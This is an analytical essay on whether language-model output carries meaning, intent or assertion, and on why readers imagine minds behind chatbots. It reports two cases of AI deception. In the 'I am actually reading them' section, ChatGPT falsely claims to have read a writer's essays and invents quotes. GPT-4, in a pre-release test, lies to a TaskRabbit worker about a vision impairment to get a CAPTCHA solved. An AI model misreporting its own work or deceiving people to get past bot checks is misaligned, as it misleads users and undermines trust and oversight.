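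That passage runs together claims of different kinds. Researchers can investigate whether a model has any representation of the world or of its reader by studying its inner workings. The passage's reason for denying this is weak, as it was in the argument about meaning, because a model may acquire something that its training data don't contain. The claim about intent is harder to dismiss, and Bender states it more carefully in later talks by comparing machines. A "No parking" sign, like a recorded announcement, only represents the intent of whoever put it up. The designers of an automated flight-booking system from 1990 made it ask for a departure city because they wanted that information, so their intent is close to the question's meaning. The designers of a chatbot intend it to keep people engaged, or to continue a text plausibly, and neither aim has much to do with what a given sentence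 says.

*Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology* (Bender, 2024) describes a search Bender made in March 2020 for an urgent-care nurse line for an older relative. Google pulled a phone number from a web page, but it was for the wrong service. The blame can be divided, because the health service is responsible for its page and Google is responsible for suggesting that this part of the page answers the question. When a chatbot produces a wrong number, there may be no page, and so no author responsible for the number itself.

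The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels went further in "Against Theory" (1982). They imagine someone walking along a beach who finds squiggles in the sand that spell the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal". A wave washes up and recedes, leaving the second stanza below the first. The walker has to decide whether somebody is responsible, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or whether the marks are an accident of erosion. Knapp and Michaels argue that accidental marks would only resemble words, so they wouldn't be a poem, even one without an author.

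Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a similar conclusion about chatbots in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, when a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence isn't true, because it has no literal meaning.

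This is hard to believe, and the beach is a poor comparison. The sea has no connection with English, so a stanza in the sand would be a coincidence. A chatbot's sentences are in English because people wrote the text that shaped its parameters. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that this history is what matters. They agree that marks left by a wave aren't words, but hold that a chatbot selects real words, which it acquired from people who used them.

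They also deny that human words get their meaning from the speaker's intentions. Someone who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. She didn't intend to use that word, but her sentence is false rather than meaningless, and she would lose the point in a quiz. Similarly, a doctor might accidentally send a nurse a text message meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient has understood the message correctly but is mistaken about what the doctor intended.

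A defender of Knapp and Michaels could reply that slips and misdirected messages have meaning only because people usually intend what they say. That is plausible, but a chatbot's output also appears among people who use the same words intentionally. Stone and Stojnić therefore make the stronger case about whether the output is language. They leave open whether Claude itself means anything by its sentence about Madrid, and on that question they partly agree with the critics. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that score well with a model of human raters' preferences. Nothing guarantees that these scores consistently favor conveying one particular proposition, let alone conveying it by getting the user to recognize an intention. The training therefore doesn't require communicative intent, but such intent may still develop, just as people want things besides offspring even though evolution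 selects for reproduction.

### Reading intentions off behavior

If the training method doesn't settle whether a model has intentions, its behavior might. The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career defending the view that behavior can settle such questions. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, as with a falling stone, or from its design, as with an alarm clock. One can also assume that it has certain beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever is rational given those. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often do so by asking what it "wants" and what it "knows" about the board. Dennett held that if this third strategy works reliably across a wide range of behavior, then the thing has beliefs and desires, and there is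 no deeper fact about whether it really has them.

This is a serious argument when applied to chatbots. Someone who asks for a birthday message for a shy colleague will predict the output far better by supposing that the chatbot is trying not to embarrass the colleague than by studying its parameters. People also infer one another's intentions mostly from behavior. But the same predictions may fit another hypothesis. A theatergoer can predict much of what an actor will do by asking what Hamlet wants, though the actor isn't trying to avenge his father. Similarly, a system that outputs what a considerate writer would write would behave much like one that intends to be considerate. Their behavior would differ mainly where the imagined writer would know or do something that the first system doesn't. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore examines a model's internal representations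 as well as its dispositions to act. Dennett himself was alarmed by chatbots, which he called "counterfeit people" in a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, and he wanted governments to outlaw passing them off as real ones.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the boldest case for machine intentions in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from the observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Answering is a speech act, speech acts are actions, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals, so anyone who grants that ChatGPT answers has strong reason to grant that it has a mind. Cappelen and Dever present this as evidence of a mind, not as a definition of one. Similarly, if Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, it's reasonable to conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. The octopus and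 Chinese Room thought experiments show at most that something could talk fluently without a mind, not that ChatGPT is likely to be such a thing.

They also reject the argument that because a model continues text, it can't be doing anything more. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player.

That criticism is fair, and it applies to anyone who thinks the phrase "text extruding machine" settles the matter. The problem is the first step, "it answers". If answering a question means performing a speech act, critics will say that ChatGPT only produces text that serves as an answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are excellent at detecting minds, with a success rate they would put well over 99 percent. They dismiss the counterexample of sticks that wash up on a beach and spell "Help me!" because it doesn't happen.

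But people built up this record when almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. A birdwatcher who has never confused a robin with another bird may have lived where no other bird looks like a robin. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge this problem in a footnote. They accept that if people were detecting something that normally accompanies minds, we shouldn't expect them to be reliable when one occurs without the other, but they doubt that people recognize minds this way. The argument needs better evidence for this empirical claim than people's success with one another.

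### Libraries, librarians and Marion Starlight

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald approach intentions differently in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). A library contains a great deal of meaning but means nothing itself, since the meaning comes from the people who wrote the books. Lederman and Mahowald call the view that language models are like this "bibliotechnism", and they begin by defending it. They argue that even a sentence nobody has written before could inherit its meaning from the human writing that shaped it, somewhat as a photocopy inherits its meaning from the original.

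Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for this view. They asked GPT-4 to give a historical figure a new name and describe the person's life. It produced "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid during the Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Starlight appears to be Robespierre. But nobody whose writing was in the training data called Robespierre by that name, so the name can't have inherited its reference from them. The user didn't choose Robespierre, and the developers didn't know the name would exist. One explanation is that the model intended to refer to him, which would make it more like a librarian than a library. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, on a view like Dennett's, even very simple creatures can have intentions, so a model could have them without being conscious or even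 intelligent.

Stone and Stojnić think no intention is needed here either. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and produces the same description, but who means to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and misremembers the facts. They say the text is still about Robespierre. Many people would say the friend was talking about Barras and got his life wrong, and if that is right, intentions matter more than Stone and Stojnić allow. It would help to know how the model goes on using the name. If it consistently gave Starlight's birthplace as Arras, and supplied other facts about Robespierre that weren't in the first description, something in the system would be keeping track of a particular man. That would be part of what people expect of an intention to refer, though not Grice's intention to affect an audience.

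### Asserting something and answering for it

Some philosophers define assertion without mentioning intentions. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion into those that define it by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. Grice's approach is one of the causal theories. On the other theories, a machine might assert things without the right states of mind causing its words.

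In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being an asserter. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict the next token fails the first requirement, because its function is to continue text, whether fact or fiction. A model with further training for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that it still fails the second. Assertion is a social practice with rules, and people who break them lose credibility or are reprimanded. Users can stop trusting a chatbot, but it's hard to see what it would lose as a result.

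This account relaxes the demand for intent but still denies that current models assert anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously both the case that chatbots make assertions and the objections to it. They suggest an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", modeled on the speech of young children, who tell people things before they have fully mastered doing so.

Perhaps it doesn't matter much whether machine text counts as assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a challenge about airport loudspeakers. If an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, why isn't it one when a computer makes the same announcement? An enthusiast for language models could agree to call the computer's version "quasi-assertion" and add that passengers learn about their gate equally well from either. How the listener comes to know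 may not depend on what the speaker believed beforehand.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) disagree in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that a machine's claims can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong as stated, because a low reading on a thermometer with a long record of accuracy gives anyone a good reason to take a coat, whoever made the thermometer.

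But a thermometer reports only temperature, and people can check how accurate it has been. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and its accuracy on capital cities is little evidence of its accuracy on refunds. When listeners can't check a claim, they normally rely on a speaker who will be held responsible if it is wrong.

One candidate is the developer. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's outputs can be true or false because its programmers designed it to yield true sentences relevant to the user's query. This explains why a false answer counts as a malfunction, but not how a particular sentence comes to be about a particular thing, since the programmers never considered that sentence. Stone and Stojnić contrast chatbots with banks' form letters, whose designers did decide what information the text should convey.

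The user is another candidate for the speaker. Someone who has a chatbot write a letter and then signs it has asserted its contents, and Butlin and Viebahn accept that AI systems can produce such proxy assertions for people. But a user who asks a chatbot a question can't be the speaker who tells her the answer. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also disputes the common solution of treating a chatbot's owners as speaking through it, because commitments in speech hold between particular speakers and the owners aren't taking part in the conversation.

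Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that passengers could claim a reduced fare after traveling, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay because it had been negligent about the accuracy of its website. Nobody had to show that the chatbot, or anyone at Air Canada, intended to say something false. The law can therefore supply some of the accountability that Bender and colleagues found missing, by treating the chatbot as a company's product rather than as a speaker, at least where a company deploys it and the customer can prove a loss.

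### Having something at stake

Some critics think that current language models couldn't be speakers, whatever the law does. Reto Gubelmann argues in *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024) that using language, apart from some marginal uses, is acting, and that acting requires intentions. According to Gubelmann, only autonomous organisms have intentions, whereas language models are mechanisms whose purposes come from outside, so they don't answer questions. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever reason in the opposite direction, from the premise that the models answer questions to the conclusion that they have intentions. Both sides accept that answering requires intentions, so they disagree about whether it is more certain that the models answer or that they lack intentions. Gubelmann's title includes "for now" because he thinks that these models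 have taken a first step toward the kind of self-organization that agents have.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, explain in more detail what might be missing. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which treats language as something that living bodies do together. People constantly repair misunderstandings as they talk, and one study they cite found a request for clarification about every 84 seconds. People also take risks when they talk, from slight embarrassment during small talk in a waiting room to the loss of a job or a friendship. ChatGPT risks nothing and feels no guilt or responsibility for its output. Birhane and McGann therefore call all of that output "fabrication", even when it is accurate, because the same process produces accurate and inaccurate text.

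Birhane and McGann's example of real linguistic agency is "algospeak". People invent this coded vocabulary, such as "unalive" for "dead", to get past automated moderation because they badly want to discuss something that a platform suppresses. Birhane and McGann doubt that a model would ever invent such words unprompted.

Having something at stake explains why people care about being believed, and it fits Butlin and Viebahn's requirement about sanctions. It is less clearly necessary for meaning something. A dying woman with no heirs and no reputation to protect can still tell a nurse where the key is. Enactivists would answer that she learned to speak as someone with a great deal to lose, and that she is still a living body. But that makes being alive the requirement, which needs more support than the fact that all speakers so far have been alive. "Fabrication" is also a doubtful word for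 accurate output, since nobody calls a correct memory a fabrication, even though human memory uses much the same processes when it is right as when it is wrong.

### "I am actually reading them"

Stone and Stojnić discuss at length a ChatGPT conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published as screenshots in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent and had supplied links to them. ChatGPT lavishly praised each piece. When she became suspicious and asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." It hadn't retrieved the essays, and it went on to quote lines about Madonna and Instagram that she had never written.

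ChatGPT's statement was false, and calling it false counts against the view that chatbot output is meaningless. Someone who holds that view has to say instead that ChatGPT produced marks that readers tend to interpret as a false claim. Stone and Stojnić find this sort of wording cumbersome, and it adds nothing here, because Guinzburg's complaint was about what the sentence said.

Whether the claim was a lie is a separate question. On the usual definition, a liar asserts something she believes to be false, intending to deceive. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive, because a witness can lie to a court that she knows won't believe her, but they still require her to believe that what she asserts is false. Bender's two options, lying or misinformed, presuppose a speaker with beliefs, and it's not clear that either fits ChatGPT. If the system in some way registered that no essay had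 arrived and produced the claim anyway, "lie" starts to fit. If it only produced what an obliging editor would say at that point, it may have had no belief that the claim contradicted. We can't tell from the transcript which of these happened. ChatGPT later produced a confession, but the confession wrongly implied that it had read some of the essays, so it is no better as evidence than the original claim.

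A case that Cappelen and Dever mention comes much closer to lying. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model's task was to get a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. When the testers prompted GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, it produced text saying that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The episode includes a goal, a false statement that serves it, and a written plan that depends on what the worker would believe. By Dennett's standard this is a lie, and even Grice's conditions are nearly met, since the excuse works only if the worker takes it as a sincere answer. Gubelmann would still deny that GPT-4 lied, but only because of what kind of thing GPT-4 is.

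A lie therefore requires an intention, or at least a belief and an assertion, and the evidence for these is much better in the TaskRabbit case than in Guinzburg's. Her complaint doesn't depend on the word "lie", because a company offered the public a product that gave false reports about its own operation, and the company can be at fault for that whether or not the product has a mind. The same uncertainty applies to ChatGPT's attempts to make amends, such as "I owe you a full, honest response here". Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots aren't the kind of agents that can apologize, because an apology involves taking responsibility. Anyone who accepts that should also hesitate to say that ChatGPT lied to Guinzburg, since lying requires an agent too.

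## Why readers imagine a mind behind fluent text

Guinzburg assumed ChatGPT's praise came from someone who had read her essays, until she grew suspicious. Bender thinks nearly everybody reads this way. In Weil's magazine profile *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023), Bender says people can now build machines that generate text mindlessly, "but we haven't learned how to stop imagining the mind behind it." Experiments can test the extent to which Bender is right.

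### Reading as guesswork about an author

Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that readers understand a text by reasoning about its author. She says that they keep in mind what the author knows and believes, what they share with the author, and what the author probably assumes about them. They then ask what this person must have been trying to convey by choosing those words. Bender draws on Clark and other researchers who study conversation, and she rejects the common view that an author packs a meaning into words and the reader unpacks it.

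On Bender's account, people understand text partly by imagining the mind of whoever wrote it, and they do the same with a machine's text because they have no other way to make sense of it. Suppose a woman comes home to a note on the kitchen table that reads "There's soup." She works out that her roommate wrote it, that the soup is in this kitchen, and that she may have some, though none of this is in the words. If she had promised that morning to buy soup, she would take the same note to mean that she needn't bother. To interpret it, she needs a rough idea of what her roommate knows and wants, even if the roommate isn't there to ask.

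An imagined author is harder to dismiss in a chat window than on a printed page, because each message depends on what the user has just typed, and among people only someone who is paying attention can reply that way. The word "I" adds to the effect because it refers to whoever is speaking. To make sense of "I'd leave out the mushrooms", a reader has to suppose that there is a speaker, which is easier to forget when the text says only "Leave out the mushrooms". Next-token prediction requires neither the chat format nor the word "I". Developers lay out the text as a conversation and train the model to supply one side of it, and they could train it to answer without saying "I".

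Bender may overstate how much people think about the author. In an experiment published in 2000 by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues, a listener moved objects around a set of shelves for a partner on the other side, who couldn't see into some of the compartments. When the partner asked for the small candle, listeners often looked at an even smaller one that only they could see, and some reached for it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* reports evidence of a similar egocentric bias when people talk to language models. Someone who interprets words from her own point of view may still imagine a mind behind them, but one largely like her own, so a chatbot's reply would seem to mean whatever she would have meant by it.

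### Triangles and a psychotherapist

People attribute minds even to things that don't use language. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living things, mostly people, who fought, chased each other and hid in a house.

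The students presumably didn't believe that a triangle could be angry. "The big one chases the little one into the house" is also much shorter than a description of the film in angles and distances. The experiment therefore shows how readily people describe movement in terms of wants and fears, but it is weak evidence of what they think is really there.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, the first famous chatbot, in 1966. As Bender and Hanna explain, he named it after the working-class character in *Pygmalion* who learns to mimic upper-class speech. The program searches the user's message for keywords, each with rules for building a reply. Some rules swap "you" and "I" and put the remaining words into a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" produces "What makes you think I hate you?" Others use only the keyword, so any message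 containing "everybody" can produce "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

In its best-known version, ELIZA imitates a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because it requires hardly any knowledge of the world. In his 1966 paper, he points out that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume that the question has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users likewise supply the purpose themselves and attribute it to the program, as Bender describes.

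In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that he had been wrong to expect that anyone who saw ELIZA's rules would realize the program understood nothing. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychotherapists wanted to use it to treat more patients. Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and he spent much of the rest of his life criticizing artificial intelligence. The tendency to credit a computer with understanding because it produces fluent language is now called the ELIZA effect.

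These stories are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. They are one man's recollections, and the secretary may have asked him to leave the room simply because what she was typing was private, whether or not ELIZA could understand it. Someone writing in a diary would also want a colleague to leave, without thinking that the diary understands her.

### Manners toward computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University ran laboratory experiments on the subject. In one, people were tutored by a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for them than when a second computer did, as though to spare its feelings. *Talking body*, a later study of voices and bodies in artificial agents, lists related results. People thought better of a computer labeled as a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender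 stereotypes to computers.

Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed this work in 2000 and argued that the responses were "mindless". The participants were used to computers and denied that they would treat one as a person, so Nass and Moon concluded that certain cues had set off social habits without changing anyone's beliefs. They proposed three such cues, all of which a chatbot supplies: output in words, interactivity, and a role that people normally fill.

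The finding hasn't held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original 1994 study and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) She suggests that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new. *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one attempt to reproduce a 1999 study of politeness. That attempt, made in 2020 with a robot, failed. *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate toward robots than they are toward other people.

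Nass's participants may never have responded as strongly as he thought, since a failed replication can't show whether people have changed or the first result was a fluke. If Heyselaar's explanation is right, though, this part of the tendency is a habit that people can lose, and the same might happen with chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which repeats a 2019 study of chatbots with a conversational style, gives a slight hint of this. The style still made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than before. But a current chatbot gives people far more reasons to respond socially than a desktop computer from 1994 did.

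### Guessing who wrote it

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published six experiments, with 4,600 participants, on whether people can tell a machine's text from a person's. Participants read short self-introductions for dating sites, prospective guests or employers, some written by people and others by language models. They guessed right only about half the time, roughly as often as they would by chance.

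The readers did follow a pattern, however. They tended to judge a text human if it used "I" a lot, contained contractions such as "don't", or mentioned family. These cues are sensible, but the language models had learned from people's writing and used the same words. When the researchers selected machine texts with many of these cues, readers judged them human more often than they did texts that people had written.

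In the standard Turing test, a judge questions a person and a machine by exchanging typed messages with both, then has to decide which is the person. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results of two experiments in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the standard test. In the first, 126 students and 158 people from an online panel chatted for five minutes. In the second, 205 new participants chatted for fifteen. A judge who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the machine as the person half the time.

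| System | Length of chat | Told to play a character? | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 5 minutes | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 5 minutes | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | no | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 15 minutes | yes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 15 minutes | yes | 56% |
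| ELIZA | 15 minutes | no | 17% |

GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges then picked it as the human over the real person nearly three times out of four, so their mistakes were systematic, as in Jakesch's experiments. The judges mostly made small talk and took typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that these traits aren't the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind.

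The most telling comparison is between GPT-4.5 with and without the instructions, which doubled its score without changing any of its parameters. Whether or not GPT-4.5 has a mind, a paragraph about slang presumably didn't change that, so the judges were responding mainly to style.

Other studies have found the same difficulty in looser conditions. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly which it was 68 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent of the time with bots. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected a language model to struggle with Finnish language and culture. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were correct in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

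All of these experiments test whether people can recognize a machine, not whether they see a mind in one. A judge who correctly identifies the machine may still believe that it understands her. If she mistakes it for a person, she is attributing a mind to the person she thinks is there, not to a machine. To find out what people believe about chatbots they know are chatbots, researchers have to ask them.

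### What people say about ChatGPT

In a survey published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults to read a short description of ChatGPT and rate its capacity for conscious experience. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67 percent allowed some possibility of it. In a Polish survey of 1,736 people, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, the figure was 74 percent.

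These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because the scale in such surveys runs from 1 (ChatGPT clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does), and any answer of 2 or more counts as allowing some possibility. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports an average rating of about 22 and a median of only 6 among 410 Americans who used the same scale. Many of the 57 percent who allowed some possibility were thus close to ruling it out, and may just have been reluctant to say "clearly". A University of Waterloo press release about the first survey said that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness", which is a stronger claim than answers on this scale can support.

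In the later study, participants also rated ChatGPT on twenty mental states. They gave it an average of 59 for states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, but only 12 for states related to feeling, such as fear and pleasure. They then answered questions about which of two countries had more people, and could change each answer after seeing one attributed to ChatGPT. These answers really came from earlier participants, so that the experimenters could control them. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling followed it slightly less. Somebody who sees a mind in a chatbot therefore won't necessarily do what it says, although participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general.

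Wording affects how conscious a language model seems to readers. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which a model seemed more conscious when it expressed doubt (such as "I might be wrong"), used an emotional tone or referred to a personal past. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes similar survey results, in which self-reflection and emotion mattered more than apparent knowledge. But some remarks that made a model seem more conscious to some people made it seem less so to others, perhaps because the second group had noticed how easily a machine could learn to produce them.

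### A reflex or a judgment?

Bender calls the process reflexive and instinctive. Reflex alone wouldn't easily explain why people grant ChatGPT memory but deny it fear, or why a hint of self-doubt affects two readers in opposite ways. The survey answers look more like the results of reflection, and some draw fine distinctions. But people answering a survey have time to reflect that they lack in a conversation. *The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 review, describes findings that people still perceive minds in systems after experimenters tell them that the systems are artificial. It also cites an earlier review in which users regularly ascribed beliefs and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none, especially when the systems used language and responded to the users' actions.

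The most likely explanation is that people respond to text in two ways. While reading, they treat it as coming from someone, because this is how they interpret text. If asked what they believe, they can step back and give a different answer. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to a person who has measured them and knows they are equal. The analogy is imperfect because nobody doubts that the lines are equal, whereas the right answer about chatbots isn't settled.

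Learning how language models work might not weaken this tendency, since knowledge might change what people believe without changing how the text strikes them. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was just a program. In 2022 an engineer at Google concluded that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient because of the way it discussed emotions and its own awareness. Google and most scientists rejected the claim, but he can't have been ignorant of computers. These are single cases, and the survey results are mixed. In Poland, more educated people were slightly more skeptical. In the first American survey, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to consider it conscious. Colombatto told Imprint, in *Tool or conscious entity?*, that she and Fleming had expected the opposite.

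Neither education nor frequent use measures understanding, though. Someone can chat with ChatGPT every day for a year without learning what a token is, and people who feel they are talking to somebody may use it more for that reason. One sign that opinion might be changing is that 43 percent of participants in the 2025 paper ruled out consciousness, compared with 33 percent in the survey 13 months before. The gap is probably more than chance, but the second group also did the task with the countries, which may have affected their answers, and two surveys are too few to establish a trend. To test the effect of understanding properly, researchers could explain next-token prediction to half the participants and compare the two groups' answers, both in a questionnaire and in the middle of a conversation.

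### How much the debunking argument proves

Philosophers call it debunking when someone undermines a belief by explaining it through causes that would have produced it whether or not it was true. The argument that readers would sense a mind in fluent text anyway is of this type, and probability theory shows how far it goes. Write M for "this system has a mind", and S for "people sense a mind in its text". The odds on M after learning S are

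odds(M given S) = odds(M) × P(S | M) / P(S | not M)

How strongly the impression of a mind supports the conclusion that a system has one depends on how often people get the same impression from systems without minds. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone initially gives a system a 10 percent chance of having a mind. If people sense a mind in 95 percent of systems that have one and 20 percent of those that don't, learning that people sense one in this system should raise the estimate to about 35 percent. If they also sense one in 90 percent of mindless systems, the estimate should rise only to 10.5 percent. The impression is then nearly worthless as evidence for a mind, but it isn't evidence against one.

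Bender writes that readers of machine text end up "imagining a mind that isn't there". Her account of reading supports the claim that they imagine a mind, but it can't show that the mind is absent, because she thinks people imagine a mind in the same way when they read a letter from a friend, who does have one. To show that it is absent, she relies on the claim that language models only manipulate linguistic form, which depends on the arguments about meaning and intent.

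Even the claim that the impression of a mind is worthless needs some care. To measure how often people sense minds in mindless systems, we need systems we already know are mindless. Triangles qualify, and so does ELIZA, whose rules anyone can read. GPT-4.5 doesn't, because whether it has a mind is the question at issue. Its Turing test score shows that people mistake it for a human, but counting that error as seeing a mind where there is none assumes the conclusion. Judges who could compare ELIZA with a real person chose it as the human only about one time in five, so people clearly don't accept just any grammatical reply as human.

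The case against relying on fluency is still strong, for a different reason. These systems learned from human writing, so even without a mind they would produce much of what a person would write. A few instructions about slang also doubled GPT-4.5's score. The general impression of talking to someone is therefore very weak evidence of a mind.

People can also fail to recognize a mind that exists. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anesthetic, partly because they believed that babies hardly felt pain. Babies can't describe their pain, while chatbots can describe pain whether or not they feel any, so both mistakes come from relying too much on words. A psychological explanation for the belief that chatbots have minds doesn't show that the belief is false. The opposite belief could also have a psychological explanation, such as people's wish to be special.

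The debunking argument also has no effect on evidence that is independent of anyone's impression. Dennett's test provides such evidence, because people can count how often its predictions fail. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes a further argument, that psychological mechanisms like those in people would best explain why the predictions succeed. The ELIZA effect isn't a problem for either argument, although the example of the actor who plays Hamlet is a problem for both.

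In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody, including experts, knows whether AI systems are or soon will be conscious. He accepts that AI consciousness may be impossible in the near term but denies that this is obvious, since leading scientific theories allow for it. According to global workspace theory, one of these, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to many specialized processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's proponents, have compared the human workspace with a structure that other researchers found in the middle layers of a language model. They see close similarities but also important differences, including in the model's sense of self. They base the comparison on the model's internal workings rather than on how humanlike its conversation seems.

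## The case that meaning can be learned from text alone

Someone who rejects Bender and Koller's definition of meaning can accept everything they say about training data and still think a language model learns meaning from it. Some opponents hold that a word gets its meaning mainly from its connections with other words and ideas. Others hold that a word refers to something because of how a community has used it, regardless of what the person using it knows. Some researchers have also tried to prove how much meaning a learner could recover from text, and then to find that meaning in real models.

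### Postage stamps and the king of San Francisco

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that many words mean something without referring to anything. Nobody can point to the referent of "justice" or "wit". The phrases "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine" make sense, though nobody has built the first and nobody could build the second. San Francisco has no king, yet people can work out that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. Two expressions can also share a referent but differ in meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once took them for separate objects.

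Piantadosi and Hill think reference doesn't settle the meaning of a word even when the word names an ordinary object, such as a postage stamp. People who know the word know, roughly, that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. Their knowledge can't be a mental catalog of stamps, because nobody has considered all the possible kinds. A country could make its stamps out of glass, print them too small to see, or make them bigger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Knowing that stamps are paid for also let everyone understand right away, when credit cards were introduced, that they could buy stamps with them.

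Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. A standard illustration is the equation f = ma, or force equals mass times acceleration. The equation doesn't exactly define any of the three terms, but much of what people understand by each comes from its relation to the other two. Few people can explain what mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about it still have meaning. If meaning works this way, a model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has learned part of what "stamp" means. Whether it has learned this depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so we can't rule it out from the training data or the training task alone.

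Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach conceptual roles because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to physicists working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity causes. They also cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some proteins fold around a zinc ion. AlphaFold's training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of the protein correctly around the place where one would be. This is a good example of inferring a hidden cause from its effects, but AlphaFold only produces a gap of the right shape, with no indication that the missing thing is zinc.

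Words without referents are less of a problem for Bender and Koller than they may seem. They allow intents to concern imaginary worlds, and such a world could have a king of San Francisco. The phrase "king of San Francisco" also makes sense only to people who know what a king is, just as "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense only to people who know about aphids and accordions. Even if some expressions can have meaning without referents, it doesn't follow that all of them could at once.

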